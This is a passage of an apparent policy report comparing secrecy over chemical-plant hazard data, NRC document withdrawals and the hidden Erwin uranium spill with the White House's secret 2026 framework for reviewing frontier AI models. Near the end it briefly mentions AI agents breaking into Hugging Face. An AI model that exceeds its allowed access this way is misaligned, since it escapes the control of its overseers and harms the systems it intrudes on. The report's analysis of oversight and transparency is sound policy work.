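| How far the release would travel, how many people live within that distance, and which schools and hospitals are there | Most useful for choosing a target | Reading rooms |
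| Chemical, quantity released and cause of the release | Less sensitive, but still a real risk | Reading rooms |
| Safety measures counted in the estimate | Least likely to help, or already public | EPA's website |
| Whether a given address might be in a danger zone | Not one of the plan's own entries | Online, by phone or by post |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) requires the government to provide at least 50 reading rooms. Visitors must show photo identification and sign in. They may read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country, and for additional plants near their home or workplace if they prove where they live or work. They may take notes but may not photocopy or remove the documents.

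Letting readers take handwritten notes was a compromise. Some people objected that activists would copy the scenarios by hand and post them. The agencies answered that handwritten notes would take a long time to collect and would carry less authority than a government document. At the limit of ten plans a month, one person would have needed 125 years to read all 15,000, but a hundred people could have done it in 15 months. The limit would therefore slow an organised group without stopping it.

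Critics faulted the rule for giving the public too much access or too little. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) warned that activist groups would probably post the information. At a public hearing in May 2000, reported by Nash, John Chelan of the public-interest group Unison offered a system that would let people read the data online, but not anonymously. That would have met the Justice Department's main concern without making anyone travel to a reading room. The 1999 law had required EPA to set up a database that the public could read but not copy, though the 2000 rule only authorised one.

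### Fifteen visitors a year

The federal government opened 55 reading rooms. According to EPA's *Statement Supporting the Renewal of Information Collection*, written about 15 years later, most required an appointment. EPA had expected about 1,500 local emergency planning committees to ask for the scenarios, which they could then show to residents, but it received 40 requests in three years.

By 2022, EPA estimated that only 15 people a year visited the federal and state reading rooms, or roughly one visitor for every four federal rooms. EPA wrote in its *Information Collection Request Submitted to OMB for Review and Approval* (2022) that the pandemic had greatly reduced or stopped visits, but that they had already been falling because more people were using the Right-to-Know Network's website.

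EPA had predicted much of this in 2000. Its assessment found that people rarely asked for paper records. Local committees received only about 3,500 requests a year for data on hazardous chemicals, though about 560,000 sites had to supply such data. An environmental group's website that ranked polluters and explained the health effects of their chemicals drew more than half a million page views a month. Few people came to the public meetings that the 1999 law required, even when personally invited. Companies had more success with displays in places such as shopping malls.

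Inconvenience is only part of the explanation. People could check an address online, yet EPA expected only 262 a year to do so. That may be because the tool showed them that they might live in a danger zone, but not which plant was responsible.

Fear of punishment also kept information from the public. EPA's assessment found that many local officials were unwilling to obtain the scenarios, or even to describe them, for fear of disclosing something by accident. The law punished only wilful disclosure and expressly allowed officials to describe the contents, but a volunteer on a local committee had little reason to risk prosecution.

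Many companies had meanwhile put worst-case results online in their plan summaries, which the law did not restrict, and some activist groups had posted their own estimates based on other public data. EPA considered those estimates less accurate, and some exaggerated the danger. Restricting the official figures therefore left the public with worse ones, though it also denied terrorists a complete and reliable list.

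After the attacks of September 2001, EPA took the less sensitive parts of the plans off its website too, and people had to request them. It is very hard to tell whether any of these restrictions prevented an attack. A long period without an attack could mean that secrecy worked, that guards and fences worked, or that few terrorists were interested in chemical plants. The effect on accidents is just as hard to measure, because EPA had predicted benefits from easy public access, which the public never had.

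### The map that EPA put up and took down

EPA moved back towards openness under President Biden. On 1 March 2024 it launched an online tool that let people look up plants covered by the programme. It also made a rule that would give more information about a plant to people who lived, worked or spent significant time within six miles of it (Jones Day, *The Future of EPA's Risk Management Program May Be Found in History*, 2025).

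The tool listed the safety records and hazardous substances of nearly 12,000 plants. The 2000 rule still barred EPA from posting the distances and population figures that the Justice Department had considered most dangerous. The security objection was therefore weaker than in 1999, but it still had some force, because a national collection of addresses and chemicals makes it easier to draw up a rough list of targets.

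Industry groups asked the Trump administration to remove the tool. EHN's *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure* names the American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's main trade association, among them. The groups cited security while also lobbying to undo Biden-era regulations. Their lobbying does not prove the security concern was false, but removing the tool also spared their members questions from neighbours.

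EPA shut the tool down late on Friday 18 April 2025, according to The Lever's *The Government's Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). An EPA spokesperson told The Lever only that the agency was re-evaluating it. The following week, the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters (2025), whose members include labour and environmental groups, asked for it back.

The coalition then added the plants to its own map. According to the Environmental Protection Network's *Public Resource*, users can see how close the plants are to schools and hospitals. The Competitive Enterprise Institute had been right that activists would publish such information. But the coalition's map also weakens the case for removing EPA's tool, because attackers can use the map while residents have lost a source they could treat as official.

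In February 2026, EPA (2026) proposed to loosen the safety programme itself. It wanted to drop burdens on plants where no specific data showed that the existing standards reduced accidents. EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data, objected that the agency also used the risk of terrorism and the cost to companies to justify giving the public less information. EDGI argued that the cost was negligible compared with the plants' revenues, and that people could not comment properly on the proposal without the data tool.

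EPA has demanded stronger evidence for safety standards than for secrecy. It wanted specific data showing that the standards prevent accidents, but no one ever produced comparable data on how much publishing the plans increases terrorism. An agency can reasonably act on a threat before it has such data. EPA could then accept the same uncertainty when deciding how to prevent accidents, which have already killed and injured people.

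The reading rooms outlasted the website. The 2000 rule was still in force in August 2026, with the same limit of ten plants a month.

### Bayer and the barge dock

The FBI's objection to posting the scenarios reflected a real security concern, however strong or weak it was. Bayer CropScience cited security for a different purpose after an accident at its pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia.

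On 28 August 2008 a tank there exploded, killing two workers, Barry Withrow and Bill Oxley. People felt the blast ten miles away, according to Stupak's *Opening Statement* (2009). The explosion was 80 feet from a tank that could hold up to 18 tons of methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed so many people in Bhopal.

The Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, planned a public meeting near the plant for 19 March 2009. Schneier recounts in *Hiding Behind Terrorism Law* that Bayer's lawyers met the board in Washington that February and warned it not to reveal details of the accident or the plant's layout. They cited the Maritime Transportation Security Act of 2002, which requires waterfront sites to have plans to guard against terrorists. Parts of those plans can count as "sensitive security information", which officials may share only with people who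 need to know it.

Bayer's plant had a barge dock on the Kanawha River. Burton, in *Courage, Bayer CropScience Style*, quotes a report that the company considered its entire 400-acre site to be covered by a security law because of the dock. The law did apply to the plant, and a detailed map of the site might help an attacker. But the law was about security plans, so it gave Bayer little basis for withholding an account of a chemical accident from the people who lived nearby. The Federation of American Scientists (2009), in *Secrecy Shuts Down Briefing on 2008 Chem Accident*, thought the company's claims did not seem well-founded.

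The board cancelled the meeting while it examined them, so Bayer won a delay without having to prove anything. The Coast Guard, which enforces the maritime law, then reviewed what the board planned to present, and the board rescheduled the meeting for 23 April.

Two days before that date, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the company's secrecy. Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, conceded in written testimony that the company had used the label partly out of "a desire to limit negative publicity generally about the company". Control Global's *Bayer Cropscience accused of cover-up in House hearings* quotes another motive from the same testimony, which was to avoid public pressure to switch to other technologies and so make and store less methyl isocyanate.

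Companies rarely admit to such motives. The admission also supports EPA's theory of 2000 that people who know about a hazard will press a company to reduce it, since Bayer evidently thought its neighbours might succeed. But Buckner conceded only that this was part of the motive, so Bayer may also have been worried about security. A company can have both motives for the same redaction, and a reviewer who asked only whether Bayer had any real security concern would have let it hide far too much.

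The accident investigators also had findings that Bayer had reason to dislike, including poor training, overworked staff and safety devices that workers had bypassed, according to SEJ's *After Secrecy Claims, Bayer's Own Lapses Revealed Biggest Threat* (2009). AP (2009) reported that congressional staff found the company had also withheld critical information from emergency responders. Concern about terrorists could not justify that, because the responders needed to know what was burning.

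Bayer's tactic failed. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Committees Request Full Review Of Bayer's Continued Use*, legislators asked the Chemical Safety Board to study whether the plant could reduce or stop its use of methyl isocyanate, the debate the company had hoped to avoid. A bill drafted in the Senate (2009) that June proposed to ban using the label to conceal violations of the law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

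### What carries over to AI documents

The board needed no one's permission to meet, but it cancelled its meeting while Bayer's claim was under review because it was unsure of the law. An AI regulator or evaluator might do the same when faced with a developer's lawyers. The Coast Guard could at least settle the matter within weeks, since it knew the maritime law and had no stake in Bayer's reputation. Neither California nor New York has named anyone to settle claims about AI developers' redactions.

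The two assessments Congress used for chemical plants would also suit AI. The Justice Department made the case for secrecy, EPA made the case for openness, and the public could criticise both before the rule was final. California and New York let each AI developer weigh secrecy against openness itself, even though it has an interest in the result.

Facts about AI can also be sorted by how much they would help an attacker, but the order is different. With chemical plants, officials hid the consequences of an accident and published the safety measures. A concrete wall holds back a spill even if everyone knows about it, but a filter on an AI model may work less well against someone who has read its specification. Information about consequences is less useful to a thief, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and their names are already public.

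The biggest difference between chemical plants and AI is geography. A plant's hazard is fixed in place, so the government could identify the people living nearby and give them more information than it gave to others. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, the victims may live on a different continent from the developer. Officials couldn't use people's addresses to decide who had the strongest claim to see AI risk reports, so access to a reading room would have to depend on visitors' expertise or public role.

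Secrecy can also be more complete for AI than for chemical plants. People near a plant can see the tanks, and a determined group can estimate how far a gas cloud would spread. Outsiders have no similar way to learn how an unreleased model behaved in a company's tests. Withholding the results is therefore more effective against attackers, but it leaves the public without even a rough substitute.

Fifteen visitors a year is too few for a programme meant to inform the neighbours of thousands of plants. It might be enough for an AI risk report if the visitors were skilled enough to find mistakes and free to describe them. A few people at METR found errors in Anthropic's reports that other readers could not have found. The public learned little from the access given to local officials who were afraid to describe the chemical scenarios.

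## What did nuclear regulators gain and lose by withdrawing documents after 9/11?

Local officials often kept quiet about the chemical scenarios because they were unsure what the law let them say. The nuclear industry had a more exact law, written by Congress two decades before the attacks of September 2001. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses US reactors and nuclear fuel plants, made its worst mistake in the years after the attacks using a much looser label.

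### Safeguards Information and "official use only"

Congress created the category of Safeguards Information in 1980 by amending the Atomic Energy Act. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the category covers a company's detailed measures for guarding and tracking nuclear material, such as security plans, and the location of certain equipment vital to a plant's safety. The commission can restrict these details only if it determines that releasing them could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft or sabotage significantly more likely. It must also apply "the minimum restrictions needed". The times of guards' shift changes would easily qualify, but a supervisor's failure to investigate a leak would not, because knowing about it does not help a thief.

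The law puts more checks on the commission than California puts on an AI developer that redacts a report. Courts can review the commission's decisions. When it makes a rule, it must tell Congress what it wants to protect and justify the rule as the least restrictive one that would work. It cannot use the Safeguards label to keep information from congressional committees. The Act also gives it no power to hide the routes and quantities of spent-fuel shipments, even though that information could help an attacker. The commission also had to report to Congress every quarter on how it was using this power, but that requirement lapsed in May 2000, before the attacks.

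People can read Safeguards Information without a security clearance, but they must show that they need to know it. A 2005 law added fingerprinting for criminal-history checks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2006) proposed matching rules and a new category called "modified handling". In *Nuclear Commission Re-proposes Secrecy Rule*, the Center for Effective Government objected that the proposal would significantly expand the definition of Safeguards Information, even though it seemed to narrow some provisions.

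| Label | Where it comes from | Who may read the document | Test for using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | Atomic Energy Act and presidential orders | People with a clearance and a need to know | Harm to national security |
| Safeguards Information | 1980 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act | People with a need to know who pass a background check | Significantly greater risk of theft or sabotage |
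| Official use only | Agency policy | Whoever the agency allows | Set by the agency |

An agency cannot refuse a public-records request just because a document is marked "official use only". It has to identify an exemption that applies. But citizens rarely request documents they don't know exist.

### Taking everything down first

In October 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its whole website offline, then restored it piece by piece while still working out what to restore. An index of its internal records lists a memo of 29 October on what staff could release, and messages from early November about whether the public could see reactors' performance indicators. This was a reasonable way to handle an emergency, because nobody could have read the whole site in a week.

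The rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission then issued were sensible as written. Staff were to judge whether information would significantly help a terrorist, and to redact sensitive details or rewrite important documents without them. Managers were to review a decision to withhold if someone outside the agency asked.

On 25 October 2004 the commission closed its online document library, ADAMS, and large parts of its website. OODA Loop's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes more documents available publicly* describes a looser test this time, under which the commission would remove anything that could reasonably be expected to aid a potential terrorist, possibly including a street map. The commission then restored documents as it reviewed them, including those about new reactors and two proposed uranium enrichment plants.

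Some restrictions lasted much longer than the emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued screening criteria for reactor documents in November 2005. But according to its *RIS 2005-31, Rev. 1*, it kept a separate policy for documents on fire protection and emergency preparedness until June 2015, when it agreed to review them like other sensitive documents. People who live near a plant have an obvious interest in being well informed about both subjects.

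### The request from Naval Reactors

The fullest record of what the commission withheld concerns two factories that made fuel for the Navy, one run by Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and the other by BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia. They were the only companies the commission licensed to make, possess and store highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons.

In May 2004 Naval Reactors, the Energy Department office in charge of that fuel, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take documents about the two companies off its public server. It made a version of the mosaic argument. According to a commission background note, Naval Reactors had concluded that public access to the documents as a collection could threaten national security. It had tested this by combining public documents, found that they could reveal vulnerabilities, and given the commission specific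 examples. That is much better evidence than Google gave the Transparency Index for withholding its computing figures.

The commission went well beyond the examples. In August 2004 it told staff to mark all future correspondence with the two companies about Naval Reactors' programmes "official use only", and it removed 1,740 documents from its public archive. It also marked the policy "official use only". Klein (2007), the commission's chairman, later explained that the policy paper mentioned a classified request and described which collections the staff would remove. Those are reasons to black out parts of the paper, but hardly to conceal the policy's existence.

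### Thirty-five litres

Eighteen months later, on 6 March 2006, Nuclear Fuel Services had an accident in the part of its Erwin plant that diluted highly enriched uranium for use in commercial reactors. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2006* (2007), workers who wanted to move an unused glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its walls, opened and drained its filters but failed to reseal the system tightly. The next time the plant pumped uranium solution through the line, about 35 litres leaked into the glovebox, ran out through its drains and spread across the floor towards an old elevator pit. A supervisor noticed yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway.

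Workers had reported yellowish liquid in the glovebox several times before. Their supervisors assumed it was natural uranium left over from testing and did not fully investigate.

If enough highly enriched uranium solution collects in a compact shape, it can start a chain reaction that gives off a sudden burst of radiation, so plants keep it in vessels too narrow for that to happen. The glovebox and the pit had no such protection. The commission thought that if a chain reaction had started in either, at least one worker would probably have become acutely ill or died.

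The spill was less dangerous to the town. *Discussion of Security Issues* (2007), the transcript of a closed Nuclear Regulatory Commission meeting in May of that year, shows that staff estimated people outside the plant might have received a dose of about 1 rem, well below the 5 rem associated with emergency measures for the public. A company official believed that the amount spilled could not have started a chain reaction under the actual conditions, but he accepted that it was a near miss because nobody had controlled how much leaked. The full volume of the transfer would have been more than enough to start one in other circumstances.

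### Who knew?

The commission knew about the spill at once, kept that part of the plant shut for about seven months, and roughly doubled its inspections of the site. Tennessee's radiation office received the inspection report in June 2006, and the commission's resident inspector talked to the mayor of Erwin in the weeks after the spill, as Klein told Congress. The commission also reported the accident internationally without identifying the plant, but Congress and the public did not learn of it for 13 months.

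In February 2007 the commission ordered the company to improve its safety culture, under a settlement that included no fine. Because the order changed the plant's licence, anyone adversely affected had a legal right to request a hearing, and the order gave them 20 days to do so. But staff had marked the order "official use only". Wald (2007) pointed out in *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* that the public could not find the notice of this right, and that nobody used it. When the commission published the order that July and offered a second chance to request a hearing, it received six requests.

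The secret came out because another law required an annual report to Congress on serious accidents and where they happened. The commissioners held a special vote to name the plant despite their own policy. The Associated Press noticed the entry and reported the policy in May 2007. Its later account, in CBS News' *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, added that the spill was one of nine violations or test failures at the company since 2005, all unknown to the public at the time.

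### "The pendulum maybe swung too far"

The transcript of the May 2007 meeting shows regulators trying to work out why they had kept something secret. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield had seen the security problem in 2004 and agreed that it needed fixing, but had never imagined that the fix would lead the commission to hide its own enforcement work. Commissioner Gregory Jaczko said that the 2004 letter specifically exempted the dilution process, where the spill happened. If he was right, the policy should not have covered the accident.

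The information was withheld partly because nobody had made a fresh decision about it. Michael Weber, who ran the commission's office for nuclear materials, said staff had marked their slides "official use only" because they drew on material the company had marked that way, and that the company was following Energy Department guidance. Weber also recalled that staff had asked in 2004 why even incident notifications would not be public. Merrifield told them they should have raised it with the commissioners, and Weber thought they had.

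Weber also mentioned that there was no large outcry when the documents disappeared. Because the policy was secret, this is weak evidence that nobody missed them.

By August, Klein was defending the decision more firmly. He wrote that information about the spill described how the plant handled highly enriched uranium inside its most secure area, so releasing it could pose a security risk. This may have been true of the room diagram, but it was not true of the February order, which the commission published in full. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Publication of Confirmatory Order and Opportunity for Hearing* (2007) confirms that staff reviewed the order again and found nothing to remove.

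Secrecy had also made the plant harder to run safely. Timothy Lindstrom, the company's executive vice president, told the commissioners that the company had "insular tendencies" because its main product and main customer were classified. It did not share good practice with the rest of the industry as much as it should have. It had since joined INPO, the industry's safety institute. INPO's confidential reports were once the subject of a long court case.

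### Congress and the new policy

House members from both parties objected, though they accepted that the commission should protect real security information. Barton (2007), the senior Republican on the Energy and Commerce Committee, complained in a letter with a colleague that the commission had withheld many documents of no security significance and had deprived people of hearings. The committee's Democratic chairman, John Dingell, and Bart Stupak, who led its investigations, sent a similar letter. Klein admitted in reply that the commission had not explicitly considered hearing rights when it adopted the policy.

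Committee staff with clearances read the classified letter from Naval Reactors on 10 July 2007, a week after the letters from Congress. Anthropic at first refused a UK committee's request for METR's full assessment, although it contained commercial secrets rather than the weaknesses of a plant holding weapons-grade uranium. The cases differ because Congress was asking a public agency that it could compel to answer. Still, the 2007 case shows that legislators can read very sensitive papers quickly when the arrangements already exist.

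The Nuclear Regulatory Commission overturned its policy on 31 August. According to its *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007), the public had no access to about 1,900 documents on the two plants dating from January 2004 onward. Staff would select for release those that gave a record of the commission's oversight, such as inspection reports, event reports and enforcement actions, and black out the sensitive parts. They had already found 60 licensing actions and six orders that could be made public, some of them concerning other fuel plants. In future the commission would release documents about the two plants with the sensitive parts redacted.

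The total may have been much larger. Facing South's *NRC public disclosure policy change* (2007) cites a news article that counted more than 12,000 withheld documents and reported that the policy applied to more facilities than the commission had first disclosed. The two figures probably cover different sets of plants.

Publishing the order in July did not change its terms. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007), Stupak still wanted to know why the commission had not sought a fine for one of the most serious violations of 2006. The commission's spokesman, David McIntyre, had already defended the decision to the Associated Press in August, saying lasting improvements were worth more than a penalty. That argument is reasonable, and the company did accept a demanding safety programme. But if the order had been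 public in February, people could have argued for a fine while their right to a hearing was new. Lindstrom himself said it would have been better to have the discussion 18 months earlier.

### Two versions of a study

The commission's dispute with the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, ended with the public learning much more. Nuclear plants store used fuel in deep pools of water. After the 2001 attacks, Congress asked the Academies whether terrorists could drain a pool and set the fuel on fire. Their panel delivered a classified report in July 2004, then spent months negotiating with the commission over what a public version could contain.

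The commission's concern was reasonable, because a good account of how to drain a pool also serves as instructions for doing it. The public letter it sent Congress in March 2005 was harder to defend, because it disputed some of the panel's conclusions before the public could read them. That month the commission also set up a task force on how public-records law should apply to this kind of security information, according to Cyr and Reyes's *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information*.

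The Academies released the public version in April 2005. It left out the details of the attacks but kept the substance of the findings and recommendations. The panel concluded that a successful attack would be difficult but possible, and that a fire could release a large amount of radioactive material. It recommended studying each plant separately and taking two fairly cheap precautions: surrounding the hottest fuel with cooler fuel and installing water sprays. A local official could use that advice to question a plant's owner without learning how to attack the pool.

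The panel also found that secrecy was hindering security. Restrictions on sharing information discouraged the commission from telling plant operators what its studies had found about the pools, even though the operators were the ones who could move the fuel. The same problem could arise with AI if a government tester found a weakness in one developer's safeguards and felt unable to warn other developers.

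### Opponents who could read the files

Anyone who wants a hearing to challenge a nuclear plant's security has to say specifically what is wrong with it. That is hard to do without seeing the security plan, which is restricted as Safeguards Information. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published draft procedures that would let people apply for access while they were still considering a challenge. It also proposed a quick appeal to the commissioners against decisions about access.

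Opponents who had already won a hearing could get access to protected documents. In 2003 Duke Energy asked to test fuel containing plutonium from weapons at its Catawba plant in South Carolina, and wanted exemptions from some of the security rules for plutonium. The Blue Ridge Environmental Defense League, a local group, opposed the exemptions. An order allowed its lawyer and its expert, the physicist Edwin Lyman, to read protected security documents but barred them from revealing the contents. They then argued the case before a licensing board in a closed session in January 2005.

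Duke still got permission for the test, but the board heard from Lyman, who understood the plans, wanted to find fault with them and did not depend on the company for future access. An outside evaluator such as METR usually understands what it is evaluating, but is only partly motivated to find fault and only partly independent of the company. Lyman could not tell the group's members, or anyone else, what was in the documents. The two sides also disagreed over which documents he needed to know about, and the commissioners had to settle some of those disputes.

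The commission did not always grant this kind of access. It refused to give the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a California group, a closed hearing on the risk of an attack on spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011.

### Security purpose and practical effect

An outsider can tell whom the commission meant to stop by withdrawing some of the documents, and how that person would have used the information. This is true of guards' routines, the layout of rooms that hold weapons-grade uranium and the steps for draining a pool. It is also true of the combinations of documents that Naval Reactors had assembled, though nobody outside the government can tell how many of the 1,740 removed documents they included. Taking down the whole website in 2001 also had a clear purpose, but only for as long as the commission needed to sort the dangerous pages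 from the rest.

The February 2007 order fails the test, since the commission found nothing in it to redact. The same is probably true of many of the inspection reports and licence changes that the commission agreed to release. There is no sign that anyone wrote the policy to hide safety failures, since it predated the spill by 18 months and the commissioners named the plant when they could have left it anonymous. The commission did benefit, because its decision not to fine the company went unquestioned until after the settlement. That doesn't show that it intended this result, and the commissioners' private remarks suggest that they too were surprised by how far the policy had spread.

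An honest mistake of this kind can be harder to catch than a dishonest one. Nobody at the commission had to lie or argue for secrecy, because the label passed from the Energy Department to the company and then to the commission's slides. California's exemption for AI incident reports could work similarly, because it covers the whole document and no official has to consider which lines would help an attacker.

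Separating out the sensitive lines afterwards was slow. The commission expected to spend until May 2008 reviewing the documents about two factories. At the closed meeting, Merrifield had suggested a simpler approach in which staff would put the few sensitive details on separate slides from the start and present the rest in public.

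## When does the government itself keep AI oversight secret?

The White House has a framework for reviewing the most advanced AI models before their release. Since August 2026 it has withheld these rules from the people they affect, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its policy on the two fuel plants.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". It also told them to write a voluntary framework for developers, which it did not classify. A developer that takes part gives the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before anyone else gets it, and "trusted partners" may then use the model before its general release.

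### What is known about the framework

Most of what the public knows about the Trump administration's AI framework comes from anonymous sources. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the public cannot download, and only those with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security. It does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models. During the review, each model would be kept in a high-security environment with a detailed log of who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) later reported that the final version had no process for telling the public about incidents.

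The White House has not published a list of the companies taking part in its AI framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the finished text with invited companies. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* named Meta among the firms waiting to see it, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia staff attended the meetings. Attending a briefing does not mean a company has agreed to submit a model, so none of this shows who has joined.

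The order says the framework is not a licensing requirement, but developers have reasons to cooperate. In June, temporary export restrictions covered two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department gave the company ninety minutes to comply, which led to a worldwide suspension of access to both models. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

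The administration gave no reason for secrecy in August, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that it did not respond when asked for one. The closest thing to an explanation came from an unnamed White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), who said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". The remark mattered later because the official treated the framework as unclassified.

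### From request to refusal

On 7 August Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) went to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The group also asked for the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the framework, and it asked similar questions about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the government had launched with the AI industry in July.

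The group wanted a quick answer because GOLD EAGLE relies on a 2015 cybersecurity law that was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended it. The law protects companies from liability when they share information. The cyber director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. By the end of August, none of the four agencies had agreed to speed up the request or released a record.

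Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, asking the court to make the agencies finish their searches by 15 September and, by 30 September, either hand over the records or justify withholding them. The Office of Science and Technology Policy soon released 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reported that nearly everything of interest in those pages was redacted. He learned almost nothing except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

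On 15 September the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, the terms the government had given AI companies for taking part in GOLD EAGLE, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both programmes. Protect Democracy no longer asked directly which developers took part.

According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the cyber director's office replied on 30 October for all four agencies that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and that every page was exempt from disclosure. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite the agreement reached in September. An agreement about which records to search for and when to answer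 normally leaves an agency free to claim exemptions, so the refusal does not by itself show that the government broke the agreement.

### The Vaughn index

The office sent its refusal with a Vaughn index, a list in which an agency describes each record it is withholding and gives its legal reason. The index is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case in which a federal appeals court recognised that a requester cannot argue about documents that only the other side has seen. It is meant to give the requester enough information to challenge the withholding without disclosing the secret material.

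| Record | Pages | Date | Exemptions cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Even this short list shows that the framework is only seven pages long, so it probably leaves a lot to officials' discretion. The messages began five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were already approving who could use certain models while the rules for doing so were still a draft. They were still sending such approvals in mid-September.

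The only record that the government identified on legal authority is a draft of the executive order, written nine days before the president signed the final version. The draft includes discussion with the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. There are good reasons to keep lawyers' advice confidential, but the name of the statute that the government relies on is not advice. The government could publish the name in one sentence, though the Freedom of Information Act gives people a right to documents, not to answers. The index has no entry for GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation.

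### Three exemptions for seven pages

Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. In its letter, the office wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". This seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. The official may have been wrong, or the seven pages may quote the classified threshold. Officials may also have classified the text later. The executive order governing classification allows this even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official approves. If the whole text was already classified on 4 August, the company staff who went through it that day should have had security clearances.

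Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The Justice Department keeps a table of such statutes, including one that protects sensitive information from foreign governments. Here the office cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose renewal Protect Democracy had wanted the public to be able to debate. The Act protects from disclosure the cyber threat warnings and defensive methods that companies share with the government. The government wrote the framework for companies, so the Act seems a poor fit unless the framework contains something that a company supplied under the Act. Although the Act is a security law, its secrecy provision exists largely to reassure companies that what they share will stay private.

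Exemption 5 covers internal government communications that would be privileged in a lawsuit, and the office cited the privileges for presidential communications, deliberation and legal advice. The privilege for deliberation lets officials argue frankly before they decide, and is unrelated to security. It fits the draft executive order much better than the framework, because the White House had declared the framework complete. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that agencies cannot use this privilege to hide the final policies they apply as law. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not law, or that the separate privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents. Either argument is weaker if officials gave the text to companies, because the exemption is for internal communications.

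The office also withheld the 28 messages under Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, because the names of trusted partners came from developers' customer lists.

### Secret tests or secret rules?

The government has a good case for keeping part of the system secret. If a developer knew the exact tests and the threshold, it could train a model to score just below the threshold and avoid review. The same details could show a foreign intelligence service which hacking abilities worry the US most. That service would also want to know where an unreleased model is stored during the review and which trusted partner has the weakest security. Some developers might refuse to hand over their models without confidentiality. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order requires submitted models to be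 protected against leaks, theft and disloyal insiders.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) accepts much of this. The group wants the rules about who decides, who gets access and on what terms, but not the classified tests or thresholds. It argues that a company cannot know what the government expects of it under secret rules, an excluded company cannot find out why it was excluded, and neither Congress nor the courts can check a decision they cannot see. It also argues that independent researchers cannot tell whether the reviews test for the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

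Part of the worry is favouritism, and the group's original request cited *Wall Street Journal* reporting that President Trump takes a close personal interest in how much companies donate to his political causes. Published criteria would make preferential treatment easier to detect, though the reporting is not evidence that any AI company bought it. Smaller developers have the more ordinary complaint that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start, a concern critics raised in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

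People who disagree about how far to regulate AI have objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the arrangement to Semafor as a "de facto licensing regime". In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

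The plaintiffs have the better argument about the framework's text. Officials could publish its rules and black out any threshold or storage site. The office replied that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. But the executive order is public and already sets the 30-day limit, so the framework presumably repeats some public information. It is also hard to see how national security would suffer if people learned which office makes the final decision or whether a developer can appeal.

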